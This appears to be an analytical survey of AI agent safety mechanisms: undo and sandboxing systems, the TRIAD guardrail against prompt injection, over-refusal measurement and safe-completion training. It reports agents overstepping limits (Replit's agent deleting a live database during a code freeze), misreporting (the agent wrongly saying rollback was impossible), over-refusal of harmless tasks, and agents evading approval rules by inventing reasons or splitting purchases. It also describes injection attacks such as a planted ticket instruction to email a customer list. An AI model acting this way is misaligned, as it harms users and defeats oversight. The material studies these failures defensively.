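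People and the classifier seem to make different mistakes. The testers rarely spotted a dangerous command among routine ones, while the classifier often recognised danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. It therefore makes sense to have the classifier look for danger and save questions for what only the user can know. On the server, a user who sees "Allow `rm -r /srv/logs`?" has to notice the problem unaided, whereas one who sees "Other teams have files here. Should I delete only your old billing logs, or move everything to other storage?" only has to decide what to do. The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that people do engage with questions like the second, but it doesn't show that their answers prevent harm.

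A randomised trial with developers working on their own projects could test this. One group would review each risky call themselves, a second would use only the classifier, and a third would use the classifier plus a few questions about what they want. Researchers would count harmful actions, harmless actions blocked and time lost in each group. They could also insert fake dangerous prompts, as the vendor did, to measure attention without putting anyone's files at risk.

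The most important unknown is how often people catch a bad action when they get one question a day instead of dozens. The testers' 17% catch rate came from the early part of sessions already full of routine prompts. If people catch far more when questions are rare, the classifier should pass more of its uncertain cases to the user. If the rate stays near 17%, agents should ask people to choose between options but not rely on them to catch dangerous commands.

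## Working on a copy, staging changes and undoing them

People who miss a dangerous command before it runs may still recognise the damage afterwards. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued in *GoEX* that checking an agent's results is often easier than checking its proposed actions. The agent can then run the action unchanged, provided somebody can undo or discard its effects. When an action can't be undone, Patil and colleagues limit the possible damage in advance, for example by letting an agent read email but not send it.

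Without such measures, the damage is often permanent. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 40% of the cases where the reports made clear whether the user could recover, the user could not. The share is probably lower for mishaps in general, since people are more likely to report disasters.

### Dry runs, copies and delays

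A dry run shows what a command would do without doing it. Before deleting files, for example, an agent can list the files that the command would delete. This takes almost no effort, but many tools don't offer a dry run, and the files may change between the preview and the real run.

Working on a copy gives better evidence, because the command really runs. Software developers usually do this with a branch in Git, the standard version-control system, and merge it when they are satisfied. But Git tracks only selected files within one directory. Zhong and colleagues also point out that an agent can delete the history, which is stored in an ordinary folder. Giving each branch its own working directory duplicates every file, as *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) notes, and Git handles large binary files poorly.

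Copying a whole project before each risky step takes time. The sandbox in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) does this with a 250 MB project. It rolled back all 20 failures in its tests, but a software installation took 6.51 seconds instead of 4.69, 39% longer.

A copy-on-write file system avoids most of this work. The copy shares each file with the original until the agent changes it, and the system then stores a separate version. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents BranchFS, a file system built for agents that creates a copy in under 350 microseconds, however large the original is. But Zhong and colleagues measured write speeds about 85% lower on BranchFS than on an ordinary file system, while their own system, YoloFS, stayed within 2%.

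Restoring the files may not fully undo an action, because a running program can still hold the discarded contents in memory. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a sandbox that restores files and memory together, and compares it with older methods.

| Method | What it saves | Time to save | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate Git working directory | Files | 0.1–1 s | 0.1–1 s |
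| Copy of the whole directory | Files | 0.1–10 s | 0.1–10 s |
| Btrfs or LVM disk snapshot | Files | 10–100 ms | 10 ms–1 s |
| Firecracker virtual machine snapshot | Running programs | 0.2–2 s | 0.12–0.7 s |
| DeltaBox | Both | 11 ms | 2 ms |

DeltaBox is fast because it saves only what has changed since the last checkpoint. In the DeltaBox tests, one step by a coding agent changed about 0.005% of the file data on average. DeltaBox also saves while the language model generates the next step, so the agent doesn't have to wait.

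In a database, the user can roll back all of a transaction's changes together until the final commit. Holding the transaction open while a user reviews it can make everyone else wait. A snapshot saves the whole database at one moment, and the user can still restore it after the commit. However, it takes up storage, and restoring it also removes whatever other people have written since.

A system can't undo a sent email, so it can only delay sending it. It holds the message in an outbox until the rest of the task has passed its checks. Delaying a call normally leaves the agent with no result to read, but *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) returns a notice that the message is queued. That notice is enough for a confirmation email, but not for a payment whose reference number the agent needs in its next step.

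Instead of deleting files, an agent can quarantine them by moving them to a holding area that a scheduled job empties later. This suits most clean-up work, but on the shared server with the full disk, moving files to a holding area on the same disk would free no space.

### Systems that give agents undo

GoEX offers an alternative to long transactions that doesn't make other users wait. A language model writes an undo command for each action, and GoEX tries out both on a small test database. But the undo command may be wrong, and sometimes no command can undo the action. For example, after an agent drops a database, nothing remains to rebuild it from. *CoAgent* (2026) therefore divides every tool into three parts. The first saves whatever the undo will need, such as the database's structure and rows. The second carries out the action, and the third reverses it. According to *POLAR* (2026),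 SagaLLM handles a task with many steps by preparing a compensating action for each step and running these actions in reverse order after a failure.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) treats the whole task as one transaction. It puts file changes in a shadow copy and messages in an outbox, then checks everything together before committing. This reveals problems that no single call shows, such as an agent reading a log that contains a secret key, summarising it and posting the summary to a chat channel. On 45 risky tasks that Chen and colleagues constructed, Cordon stopped every harmful effect before it became final, while their adaptations of existing defences stopped 14. Because all these tasks were risky, they give no false positive rate, but agents did about as well with Cordon as without it on two sets of ordinary tasks. When a user approved every risky transaction, the average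 task took 31.4 seconds instead of 25.6.

Cordon rolled back a failed step in about 4 milliseconds, and the task could continue afterwards in all 15 trials. Git's restore command was also quick, but it typically left 73 differences in the files because it didn't restore files that Git wasn't tracking, and the task couldn't continue in any of the trials.

Mohammadi and colleagues ran 500 trials in which a failure or cancellation meant that an email should not go out. Atomix, which holds emails back, sent none. A system that tries to compensate afterwards sent 400, and one that restores a checkpoint and tries again sent 200. Two other systems that held the emails back also sent none, so the delay seems to matter more than the rest of Atomix's design. But Atomix depends on correct labels, and it sent 300 emails when the researchers labelled the email tool wrongly.

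YoloFS lets the agent decide when to undo its changes. It stages every file change, shows the agent what each command changed, and lets it return to an earlier snapshot, but only the user can commit the changes. Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Code 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage. In one, a code-checking tool deleted source files. The agent noticed and undid the damage in eight projects. In the other three, the damage looked like part of the task. For example, a deployment script copied the source code elsewhere and deleted the original, and the agent accepted this as normal.

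The changes in those three projects stayed staged, so a user could still have rejected them, but the experiment didn't test whether users would. A list of deleted files is probably easier to judge than a command, but a user who approves nearly everything could approve the deletions too.

Undo can also help an agent finish its work. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets a stuck agent return both its files and its conversation history to an earlier checkpoint, keeping a note about what went wrong. This raised GPT-5.4's success rate on 82 long engineering tasks from 62.2% to 87.8%. When rewind did not restore the files, success fell to 43.9%, lower than with no rewind, presumably because the agent's history no longer matched the disk. Starting from 50 runs that had already failed, agents with rewind completed 30%, against 8% for agents that just kept going.

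The improvement was much smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing benchmark, where success rose from 78.7% to 83.1%. AgentRewind also relies on outside tests to reveal that the agent is stuck, which everyday work often lacks. Evidence on recovery is still scarce. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works, and none of the works reported how often recovery succeeded.

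### A database migration on a snapshot

A guardrail stopped the agent halfway through moving customers' addresses to a new table. The agent could have done a trial run first. Suppose it had 200,000 addresses to move.

| Step | What happens | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Snapshot | The agent loads a snapshot of the live database onto a separate server that cannot send email or reach the live system. | Delete the copy. |
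| 2. Trial | The agent runs the whole migration on the copy. | Load the snapshot again. |
| 3. Check | A program compares every address in the new table with the original. | Nothing live has changed. |
| 4. Live copy | The website pauses address changes. One transaction creates the new table and fills it, leaving the old table intact. | Roll back, or drop the new table after the commit. |
| 5. Switch | The website starts using the new table and accepts address changes again. | Switch back, and copy over any addresses entered since. |
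| 6. Clean-up | After 30 days, an administrator deletes the old table. | Restore a backup, if one still exists. |

Suppose the check in step 3 finds 60 addresses missing because the new table accepts only five-digit postcodes, so the script skipped some foreign customers. The original plan, which deleted each batch after copying it, would have destroyed those addresses on the live system. In the trial, the agent corrects the script, reloads the snapshot and runs it again. The check has to compare the addresses themselves, because a count would not reveal that the script had swapped two customers' addresses.

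Step 4 runs the tested script on the live data instead of installing the finished table from the copy. If 150 customers have changed their address since the snapshot, installing that table would restore their old addresses. The trial also gives an estimate of how long the pause will last.

The team can fully undo the migration until the switch in step 5. Once a customer enters a new address after the switch, restoring the old state would erase that address. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) produced this failure in a small test database in *Can You Undo It?*. An agent created a table, and someone later added a row to it. Dropping the table made the database look exactly as it had before the agent acted, but it also erased the added row.

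From step 5 onwards, some mistakes are final. No database command can undo showing one customer's address to another on the website or posting a parcel to the wrong house. The best time to ask a person is therefore just before the switch, when the check results are available, rather than before each command in the trial. Step 6 needs its own approval because the data is permanently lost once the last backup expires.

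### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, was building an application with the coding platform Replit's AI agent. The agent deleted the live production database during a code freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing. It had also disregarded Lemkin's instruction to show all proposed changes before making them, according to SFist (2025), and nothing enforced that instruction.

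If the agent had been connected only to a separate development database, the same command would have destroyed test data. The agent would still have broken the freeze, but it could not have reached the live records.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered the data anyway, and in a post quoted by LatestLY he wrote that the rollback had worked. An agent's account is evidently a poor guide to whether undo is available, so the owner of a system should test the restore procedure before anyone needs it. Restoring can also remove work worth keeping. According to Replit's description, quoted by The Stack, its rollback covered the user's edits as well as the AI's, along with database changes and the conversation.

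Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. According to Fortune, the company introduced automatic separation of development and production databases, improved its rollback system and started work on a planning-only mode in which users can discuss changes without risking live code. NDTV reported that Replit already had backups that users could restore with one click. Replit's documentation now describes the separation as standard, with the agent's sessions using the development database and the published application using another. A faulty change can still do damage once the user publishes it, so the migration needs checks before and after publication.

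### Where copies fall short

A test on a copy can miss problems that would occur on the live system. A migration may take a second on a test database with 1,000 rows but lock customers out of the live one for an hour. A copy with no connection to the payment service can't show how that service will respond. A full snapshot is more realistic, but it contains real customers' addresses and needs the same protection as the original.

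Combining the agent's work with other people's also needs its own check. In Waghmare and Sufi's file tests, restoring a saved file erased a colleague's later edit every time. A three-way merge, which compares both versions with their common original, removed the agent's change and kept the colleague's when they were in separate paragraphs. When both had edited the same line, the merge left the decision to a person. Even a merge without conflicts can break something, for instance if the agent renames a function while a colleague adds a call to the old name. BranchFS prevents conflicts by making the original read-only while copies exist, which wouldn't work for a shop that has to keep taking orders while an agent works.

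Developers also have to maintain these systems. Atomix needs about 17 lines of code for each tool, including a correct label for the tool's effects. Cordon either rejects tools whose effects it cannot observe or only records that they ran. When a task ends with two irreversible actions, such as a payment and an email, Atomix has to release them one after the other, so if the second fails, the first has already happened.

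### What this leaves to asking or refusing

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for restoring a state exactly. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent must have the authority to write it back, and nobody outside can have seen or acted on the changed state. An email to a customer fails the third condition as soon as it arrives. A refund can compensate for a mistaken payment, but the customer will still have been short of money for days.

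They sort tool calls into five classes, each with a suggested policy. The examples here are illustrations.

| Class | Example | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Listing the files in a project | Act |
| Restorable | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify the user |
| Compensable | Making a booking with a small cancellation fee | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| Hard to recover | Changing who has access to a system | Ask every time |
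| Irreversible | Emailing a customer | Never act without authorisation |

Reading can be irreversible too, since an agent cannot unread a password. YoloFS therefore prompts the user before an agent opens files outside the project, but lets the agent change files inside the project freely.

How much this reduces requests to the user depends on the work. On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code interrupted the user 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it, and succeeded about equally often. Waghmare and Sufi found almost no reduction when they applied their policy to 1,209 harmless recorded runs, mostly of office and customer-service tasks. The policy would have produced 1,904 requests, nine more than a simple rule based on whether a call reads or writes. Adding saved copies removed only one of those requests, because the agents mostly changed accounts and bookings or sent messages,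 and rarely edited private files.

Their catalogue of real tools supports this. Of 203 tools that change something, they labelled 115 irreversible and only 49 restorable or compensable. These labels are drafts. When one of the two researchers reviewed 148 of the catalogue's ratings with AI help, only half stayed the same. Most of the others moved to a stricter class, so the reversible share may be even smaller.

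Working on a copy is a good default for code, documents and database changes, as long as the result is checked before anyone outside relies on it. For payments, messages, disclosures and access changes, a copy or an outbox lets the agent prepare the action and show the user exactly what will happen. Someone with the authority still has to release the action, and if no one does, the agent should refuse to carry it out.

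## How much useful work revision saves

When an agent refuses a task, the user loses whatever part of it was legitimate. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the week's support tickets, and one ticket contains a planted instruction to email the customer list to an outside address. The list stays private whether a guardrail refuses the whole task or the agent drops the email from its plan and carries on, but the user gets the summary only if the agent carries on. Researchers have measured how often this kind of revision works and how many extra attacks succeed as a result, though mostly on simulated tasks.

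### Measuring over-refusal in agents

Older tests of over-refusal, such as XSTest and OR-Bench, give chat models harmless prompts and count the refusals. As *AgentBoundary* points out, these tests can't show whether an agent refuses tool calls it has permission to make. AgentHarm, a benchmark of tasks that need tools, contains both harmful tasks and harmless variants of them. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) measures how often an agent refuses tasks in each half and how it scores on the ones it doesn't refuse. These two measures distinguish an agent that is too cautious, refusing one harmless task in five and completing the rest, from an agent that attempts all five and fails at one, even though both complete 80%.

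Tests of prompt injection also measure the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that achieve their goal, and task success, which is the share of cases in which the agent still completes the user's original task.

Tests on harmless tasks can miss some over-refusal. In *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026), attackers planted fake warnings to stop agents from taking legitimate actions. Gemini 3 Flash became too cautious in these tests, but its performance stayed stable on tasks without the fake warnings.

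Recent models rarely over-refuse when they have no external guardrail. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, gives results for Claude Code on 61 malicious and 61 permitted requests. The permitted requests include sensitive work such as testing a website for vulnerabilities. Each model attempted every request ten times.

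| Model | Permitted requests completed | Malicious requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 99.7% | 83.6% |
| Mythos 5 | 99.0% | 90.7% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 98.4% | 90.3% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 90.7% |

The differences in completion are small. Mythos 5.1's entire 1.6% shortfall could come from a single request that it failed all ten times. Still, Opus 5 refused the fewest malicious requests and completed the most permitted ones, which is the usual trade-off. Anthropic also reported that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more requests it should have completed. Gupta and colleagues found the same trade-off when they strengthened the internal pattern associated with refusal in their models. This nearly eliminated unsafe calls only at strengths that also suppressed harmless tool use or made the output worse.

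Guardrails outside the model can reduce useful work more. Mercor reports that when Anthropic re-released Claude Fable 5 with a new cybersecurity classifier, its score on APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark, fell by roughly 10 points to 54.8%. The classifier flagged harmless coding requests more often and passed them to an older model, Opus 4.8, which scores 45.3% alone. If Opus 4.8 handled the flagged tasks from start to finish, and they were no harder than the others, about half of the benchmark's tasks must have been flagged. Refusing those tasks outright would then have lowered the score to about 32%, so the fallback saved over 20 points.

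A fallback that keeps the task going can also be easier to attack than the model it replaces. In one automated test of prompt injection in coding, Anthropic found that the fallback, Opus 4.8, answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1. Attacks succeeded in 9.77% of those, and in none of the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The classifier chose which model answered each request, so this isn't a clean comparison of the two.

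Guardrails don't always reduce completion. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) tested an agent called Fo on everyday errands, some of which contained traps, with a user available to answer its questions. Fo completed 71% of the errands and did only what the user had agreed to in 94% of the runs with traps. The underlying models completed 50% to 64% of the errands and kept to what the user had agreed to in 59% to 75% of the runs with traps. Fo also had better instructions and know-how, so the guardrails don't explain all of the improvement, but adding them didn't visibly reduce completion.

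### How TRIAD revises a plan

Sun and colleagues' *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* presents TRIAD, a guardrail system for tasks that are only partly unsafe. Before each tool call, the agent writes a short plan. A model called Tri-Guard reads the plan, the proposed call, the user's task, the history and the list of tools. It then writes a short analysis and makes one of three decisions.

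| Decision | When Tri-Guard should choose it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | The call is safe and serves the user's task. | The call runs. |
| Update | The call is unsafe, but the agent can still complete the task safely. | The call doesn't run. The agent reads the analysis and proposes another plan, which Tri-Guard checks again. |
| Refuse | The task itself is harmful, or no safe call would complete it. | The agent explains in plain text why it can't comply, and the run ends. |

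In the support-ticket example, the agent might read the planted instruction and plan to email the customer list. The right decision is to update. Tri-Guard would generate an analysis with three points: the user asked for a summary, the email instruction came from a ticket, and sending the list would leak private data. The agent could then go back to reading tickets.

TRIAD allows three attempts at a revision and ends the run if none passes. In the logs that Sun and colleagues examined, 93.4% of updates needed only one more round, and only 2.5% reached the limit. Other guardrails use a similar loop. *OSGuard* (2026) returns feedback to an agent that operates a computer through its screen, and the agent proposes another action from the same state. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) blocks the call permanently when the retries run out, then sends a person the full history and all the feedback.

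To train Tri-Guard, Sun and colleagues collected 5,288 tasks from existing benchmarks and had GPT-5.4 rewrite them as longer tasks. Other models then carried them out in simulated environments. Each run's label depended on the task and the tools the agent called. Harmless runs were labeled "proceed", runs in which the agent obeyed a planted instruction were labeled "update", and runs that began with a harmful request from the user were labeled "refuse". GPT-5.4 wrote an analysis and a decision for each run, and Sun and colleagues discarded those whose decision didn't match the label. They then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with nine billion parameters, on the remaining analyses and decisions.

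Tri-Guard's designers decided that a planted instruction, however alarming, never justifies abandoning the user's task. These labels reflect that decision, so Tri-Guard learned to save such tasks.

The main test used Agent Security Bench, which combines 51 ordinary tasks with 40 attacker instructions to make 2,040 cases. In indirect injection, the attacker's text arrives in the result of a tool call, like the planted support ticket. In direct injection, it is in the user's own message. Sun and colleagues treat direct injection as a stress test because attackers can rarely edit what a user types. An attack counts as successful if the agent calls the attacker's tool, even if it later stops following the attacker's instruction. A task counts as successful only if the agent completes all of the original task, which usually takes two tool calls in the right order.

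Across both kinds of injection and four agents (Qwen3-32B, Kimi 2.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1), TRIAD cut the average attack success rate from 74.45% to 10.42%. Average task success rose from 28.45% to 68.60%.

The increase in task success is partly due to how the attacks work. The planted text instructs the agent to use only the attacker's tool, so an agent that obeys can't finish the user's task. If an attack instead added one harmful call to an otherwise normal run, task success would be high even without a guardrail, and revising would save less work.

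### Changing only the guardrail model

The closest rival is TS-Guard, a guardrail model from *ToolSafe* (2026). It judges whether the user's request is harmful, whether the proposed call is linked to an attack by a third party, and whether the call is safe. The agent then gets a generic hint to try safer calls. Sun and colleagues also ran TS-Guard inside TRIAD with the same agents, tasks and tools, so only the guardrail model changed. Each cell below gives the share of attacks that succeeded, followed by the share of original tasks completed.

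| Agent and attack | No guardrail | TS-Guard | Tri-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, indirect | 88.72% / 36.39% | 4.00% / 13.21% | 6.08% / 81.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, direct | 92.42% / 6.01% | 12.67% / 4.07% | 11.18% / 73.75% |
| GPT-5.1, indirect | 27.43% / 70.42% | 3.50% / 52.28% | 11.37% / 72.75% |
| GPT-5.1, direct | 71.86% / 36.30% | 8.41% / 8.19% | 17.40% / 72.38% |

Under indirect injection, Gemini's task success was 68 points higher with Tri-Guard than with TS-Guard, while the attack success rate was only 2 points higher. With TS-Guard, Gemini completed fewer tasks than it did with no guardrail.

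The increase in successful attacks was larger with GPT-5.1. Under direct injection, twice as many attacks succeeded with Tri-Guard as with TS-Guard, and almost all of the difference came from one of the two attack wordings. When the attacker's text began with a false announcement that the task was complete, the two guardrails let through about the same share, 11.03% and 10.78%. Without the announcement, Tri-Guard let through 23.77% and TS-Guard 6.03%. This is probably because the announcement marks where the user's request ends. Without it, the guardrail has to infer which part of the message is the user's request, and a guardrail that tries to preserve that part will sometimes preserve the attacker's instructions instead.

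Under indirect injection, GPT-5.1 completed 70.42% of tasks with no guardrail and 72.75% with Tri-Guard. The model already resisted most attacks, so there were few tasks left to rescue. Newer models resist far more, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a 99.79% success rate against indirect injection in the company's internal tests. For such a model, a revising guardrail would save work mainly by avoiding false alarms.

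The refusal rate is a poor guide to how much useful work an agent completes in these tests. Under indirect injection, Gemini with Tri-Guard completed 81.25% of tasks but also had a refusal rate of 39.23%. These add up to more than 100%, so at least a fifth of the runs were counted as both completed and refused. In those runs, the agent presumably did the user's task and correctly refused the attacker's.

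TS-Guard isn't a pure example of blocking either. Inside TRIAD, its warnings came with a message that let the agent either refuse or revise, and most agents refused. A fairer test of the training is to compare Tri-Guard with Qwen3.5-9B, the model it started from, which had the same three decisions available. Averaged over all four agents and both kinds of injection, the results were:

| Guardrail model in TRIAD | Attacks that succeeded | Original tasks completed |
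|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B before training | 5.5% | 26.4% |
| Tri-Guard | 10.4% | 68.6% |

Per 100 attacked tasks, training saved about 42 tasks and let about 5 more attacks succeed. That is a good tradeoff if the harm from a successful attack is less than about eight and a half times the value of a completed task. It would be a good tradeoff for an agent that drafts reports, where a reader can catch the damage, but a very bad one for an agent that can empty a bank account.

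Neither comparison separates the effect of the guardrail's decision from the effect of its explanation. Tri-Guard sends the agent its full analysis, while *StepGuard* (2026) asks the agent to reflect on a blocked call without revealing the guardrail's reasoning. Researchers could test whether agents need to know what was wrong, or only that they may continue, by keeping the decisions fixed and varying only the feedback.

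### Harmless tasks without an attack

TRIAD saved much less work when nobody had planted an attack. Sun and colleagues found that agents with Tri-Guard did almost as well as unguarded agents on the 51 ordinary tasks from Agent Security Bench. The harmless half of AgentHarm was harder because its tasks resemble harmful ones. On average, the four agents refused 1.6% of these tasks without a guardrail, 15.6% with Tri-Guard and 16.5% with TS-Guard, so the option to revise hardly reduced over-refusal.

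The Tri-Guard guardrail lowered Qwen3-32B's score on harmless tasks mostly by causing it to refuse them. The score on all harmless tasks, where a refusal counts as zero, fell from 86.3% without a guardrail to 72.5% with Tri-Guard. The average on the harmless tasks it attempted fell only from 87.0% to 85.4%.

Tri-Guard's training suggests why. It learned to update when an attacker's text had diverted the agent, and to refuse when the user's own request was harmful. A harmless request that looks harmful contains no attacker's text to remove, so a guardrail that misjudges it will tend to refuse. More deliberation may not help. When Qwen3.5-9B reasoned at length before deciding, refusals of harmful tasks rose only from 97.7% to 98.3%, while refusals of harmless ones rose from 36.9% to 42.6%.

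To combine the two halves of AgentHarm, Sun and colleagues define a score from B, the agent's score on harmless tasks, and H, its score at completing harmful ones:

HS = 2B(1 − H) / (B + (1 − H))

This is the harmonic mean of B and 1 − H, which is low if either is low. An agent that refuses everything has B = 0 and scores zero. TRIAD raised the average from 62.4 to 80.9, but GPT-5.1's score fell from 80.3 to 79.7. Its harm score and its score on harmless tasks both fell by 8 points, so the guardrail did not improve its overall performance by this measure.

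Revising also takes time. With Qwen3-32B as the agent, the average step took 6.98 seconds with TRIAD instead of 1.88.

### Safe completions in text

OpenAI had already applied the same idea to text answers. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how the company trained GPT-5 to give the safe part of an answer instead of choosing between a full answer and a refusal. In the paper's example of the problem, o3, an earlier model, was asked two questions about setting off a pyrotechnic compound from a distance. Both asked for the same technical details, but o3 answered the neutrally worded question in full and refused the more suspicious one. It had learned to judge the user's intent, so its response depended more on how the question was worded than on what the answer would contain.

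Safe-completion training first shows the model examples of three kinds of response: a direct answer, general guidance that leaves out the dangerous details, and a refusal that offers alternatives. Reinforcement learning then rewards each response with the product of two scores between 0 and 1:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Helpfulness can come from doing what the user asked or from explaining a refusal well and suggesting something better. Safety is 1 for a response that follows OpenAI's policy and 0 for a severe violation. With invented scores for a question that has both innocent and dangerous uses, the rewards might be:

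| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General guidance and alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| The same guidance with borderline details | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

The model learns to prefer general guidance to both a full answer and a bare refusal. But the response in the last row scores slightly higher than the fully safe answer, so the product doesn't strictly limit violations, because extra helpfulness can make up for a mild one.

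Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a smaller model that differed only in this part of the training, and o3 with GPT-5. A reasoning model graded the responses to about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT. In the controlled comparison, safe completions made the model safer on dual-use prompts, where the user's intent is unclear, and left it about as safe on malicious ones. GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, although the two models differ in many other ways.

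Helpfulness improved most on malicious prompts, by more than one point on a four-point scale. Little of that gain is useful work saved, because the scale gives a bare refusal 1 and safety education 2. A model can therefore gain a point by refusing more informatively. The gain on dual-use prompts was small but is better evidence about partial help. Later work has also tried to improve refusals themselves. *ALTSTEER* (2026) makes them more constructive without moving the boundary between answering and refusing.

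People who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. In the controlled comparison, they judged 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe and 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of pairs and the refusal-trained model's more helpful in 30%.

The remaining unsafe answers were also milder. On prompts related to biological weapons, a grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The controlled model became slightly less safe on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, but Yuan and colleagues attribute this to failures that were probably low in severity.

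### From partial answers to partial actions

An answer can omit a dangerous quantity and still teach the reader something. Some tool calls can be narrowed in the same way, like the deletion that covers only one team's old logs. Others can't, such as an email to the wrong person, which shortening wouldn't fix. The milder failures may not carry over to tool calls either. The TRIAD tests count an attack as successful when the agent calls the attacker's tool, and they have no category for a call that does only some of the harm.

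Partial work can help someone do harm. *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025) describes an agent asked to carry out a deceptive research campaign. The agent gathered public background on the target and saved notes. It then refused to create a fake identity or send a suspicious link, and suggested ethical alternatives. Stopping there was much better than continuing, but the user still had the notes.

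Training a model on text answers also doesn't guarantee that it will act safely. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, found that eight open models refused AgentHarm's harmful requests 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points less often when they had tools and instructions to act. Developers therefore have to train and grade models on their actions.

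*Beyond Task Completion* (2026), a paper on training agents that operate computers, summarises several earlier methods. One teaches agents to carry out harmless requests, refuse malicious ones and ask the user to confirm sensitive actions. Its middle option between acting and refusing is to ask the user, rather than narrowing the action. Another method, FATE, turns an agent's own failures into examples of how to repair them, and selects examples for security, usefulness and few unnecessary refusals together.

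OpenAI extended safe completions to agents in its September 2026 tests of GPT-6 Astra, which grade the actions a model takes as well as its final response. Astra acted more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol on harmful requests in these tests. The agentic score measures only whether the model did anything forbidden, so an agent could score well by doing nothing. OpenAI tests over-refusal separately, and Astra improved on that too, but the agentic score doesn't measure how much of the legitimate work got done.

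### What field data would settle

The evidence for revising actions comes mainly from simulations with short tasks. In the TRIAD tests, a run on Agent Security Bench had at most five steps, no tool affected the real world, and the agent's instructions forbade follow-up questions. If the agent had been able to ask, a user who answered "no, I didn't ask for that email" might have saved many of the same tasks without a specially trained guardrail.

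Fixed attacks also make a guardrail look stronger than it would be against an attacker who adapts. Sun and colleagues used two attack wordings in the main tests and five in a smaller one. Anthropic tested two versions of an automated attacker against Fable 5.1 and its fallback on the same 40 coding scenarios. The first succeeded in 9.26% of attempts, and the second, which had more training, succeeded in 56.87%.

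Models also did much of the labelling and grading. GPT-5.4 wrote Tri-Guard's training analyses, and GPT-5.1 judged refusals in runs that included its own. Yuan and colleagues checked their automated grades against people's judgements and found that they broadly agreed. No comparable check exists for whether a revised action gave the user what they wanted.

The largest gap in the evidence is that every case in the injection tests contained an attack. Suppose one real task in 1,000 does. Out of 100,000 tasks, 100 would contain an attack. Based on the average figures, Tri-Guard would save about 42 more of those 100 tasks than its untrained version, but it would also let about 5 more attacks succeed. A difference of one percentage point in how often the two guardrails wrongly refused the other 99,900 tasks would affect about 1,000 tasks. The attack-free test can't detect a difference that small,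 because it has only 51 ordinary tasks and each one is about 2% of the set.

A company that runs agents could use a randomised trial to measure how much useful work revision saves. Whenever the guardrail flagged a call, the system would randomly refuse the task, block the call with a bare notice, or block it with a reason and a suggested alternative. Because the random choice would come after the flag, all three groups would contain about the same mix of real dangers and false alarms. The company would record whether the task was finished, whether the user kept the result or redid the work, and whether any harm came to light later. People who know the systems would label a random sample of the flagged calls, along with some the guardrail had allowed.

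About 400 flagged tasks per group would be enough to detect a 10-point difference in completion. Harm is rarer, so distinguishing a 1% rate from a 2% rate would take roughly 2,400 tasks per group. Calls that could do irreversible damage should stay out of the trial and go to a person.

If agents recovered as well after a bare notice as they did after a reason and suggestion, companies could use a simple blocking guardrail and leave the revising to the agent. If the reason and suggestion let agents complete many more tasks with no more harm, a model like Tri-Guard would be worth its extra five seconds per step.

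## Whether revising turns into working around limits

Guardrails such as TRIAD save work because the agent tries again after a block, but that persistence could also cause harm. An agent trained to find another way after every block may come to treat all limits as obstacles, and try to bypass an access control as readily as it looks for a smaller set of files to delete.

In a mild case from Anand and colleagues' business travel tests, agents often invented an urgent reason after a booking failed for lack of one. Like any revising agent, they used the explanation of why the first call failed to write a new call that would pass.

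### Telling a revision from an evasion

Revising an action becomes evasion when the new action defeats the purpose of the limit that blocked the original, even if it satisfies the limit's wording or uses a route the wording doesn't mention. One test is whether the person who set the limit would block the new action for the same reason if they saw it before it ran and knew about the blocked one.

Suppose a guardrail on a shared server blocks an agent from deleting another team's logs. The agent could instead delete old logs from the user's own service, which the administrator would accept because the other team keeps its records. The agent could also empty the other team's files without deleting them. This complies with a rule against deletion, but the administrator would object because the records would be gone.

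The second pair is harder to tell apart. A company requires a manager's approval for any purchase over $500, and a user asks for a two-year software licence that costs $900. One agent buys a one-year licence for $450 and leaves the decision about the second year to the manager. Another buys the two years separately, for $450 each. The manager would probably accept the first agent's purchase but not the second agent's purchases, which total $900 without approval.

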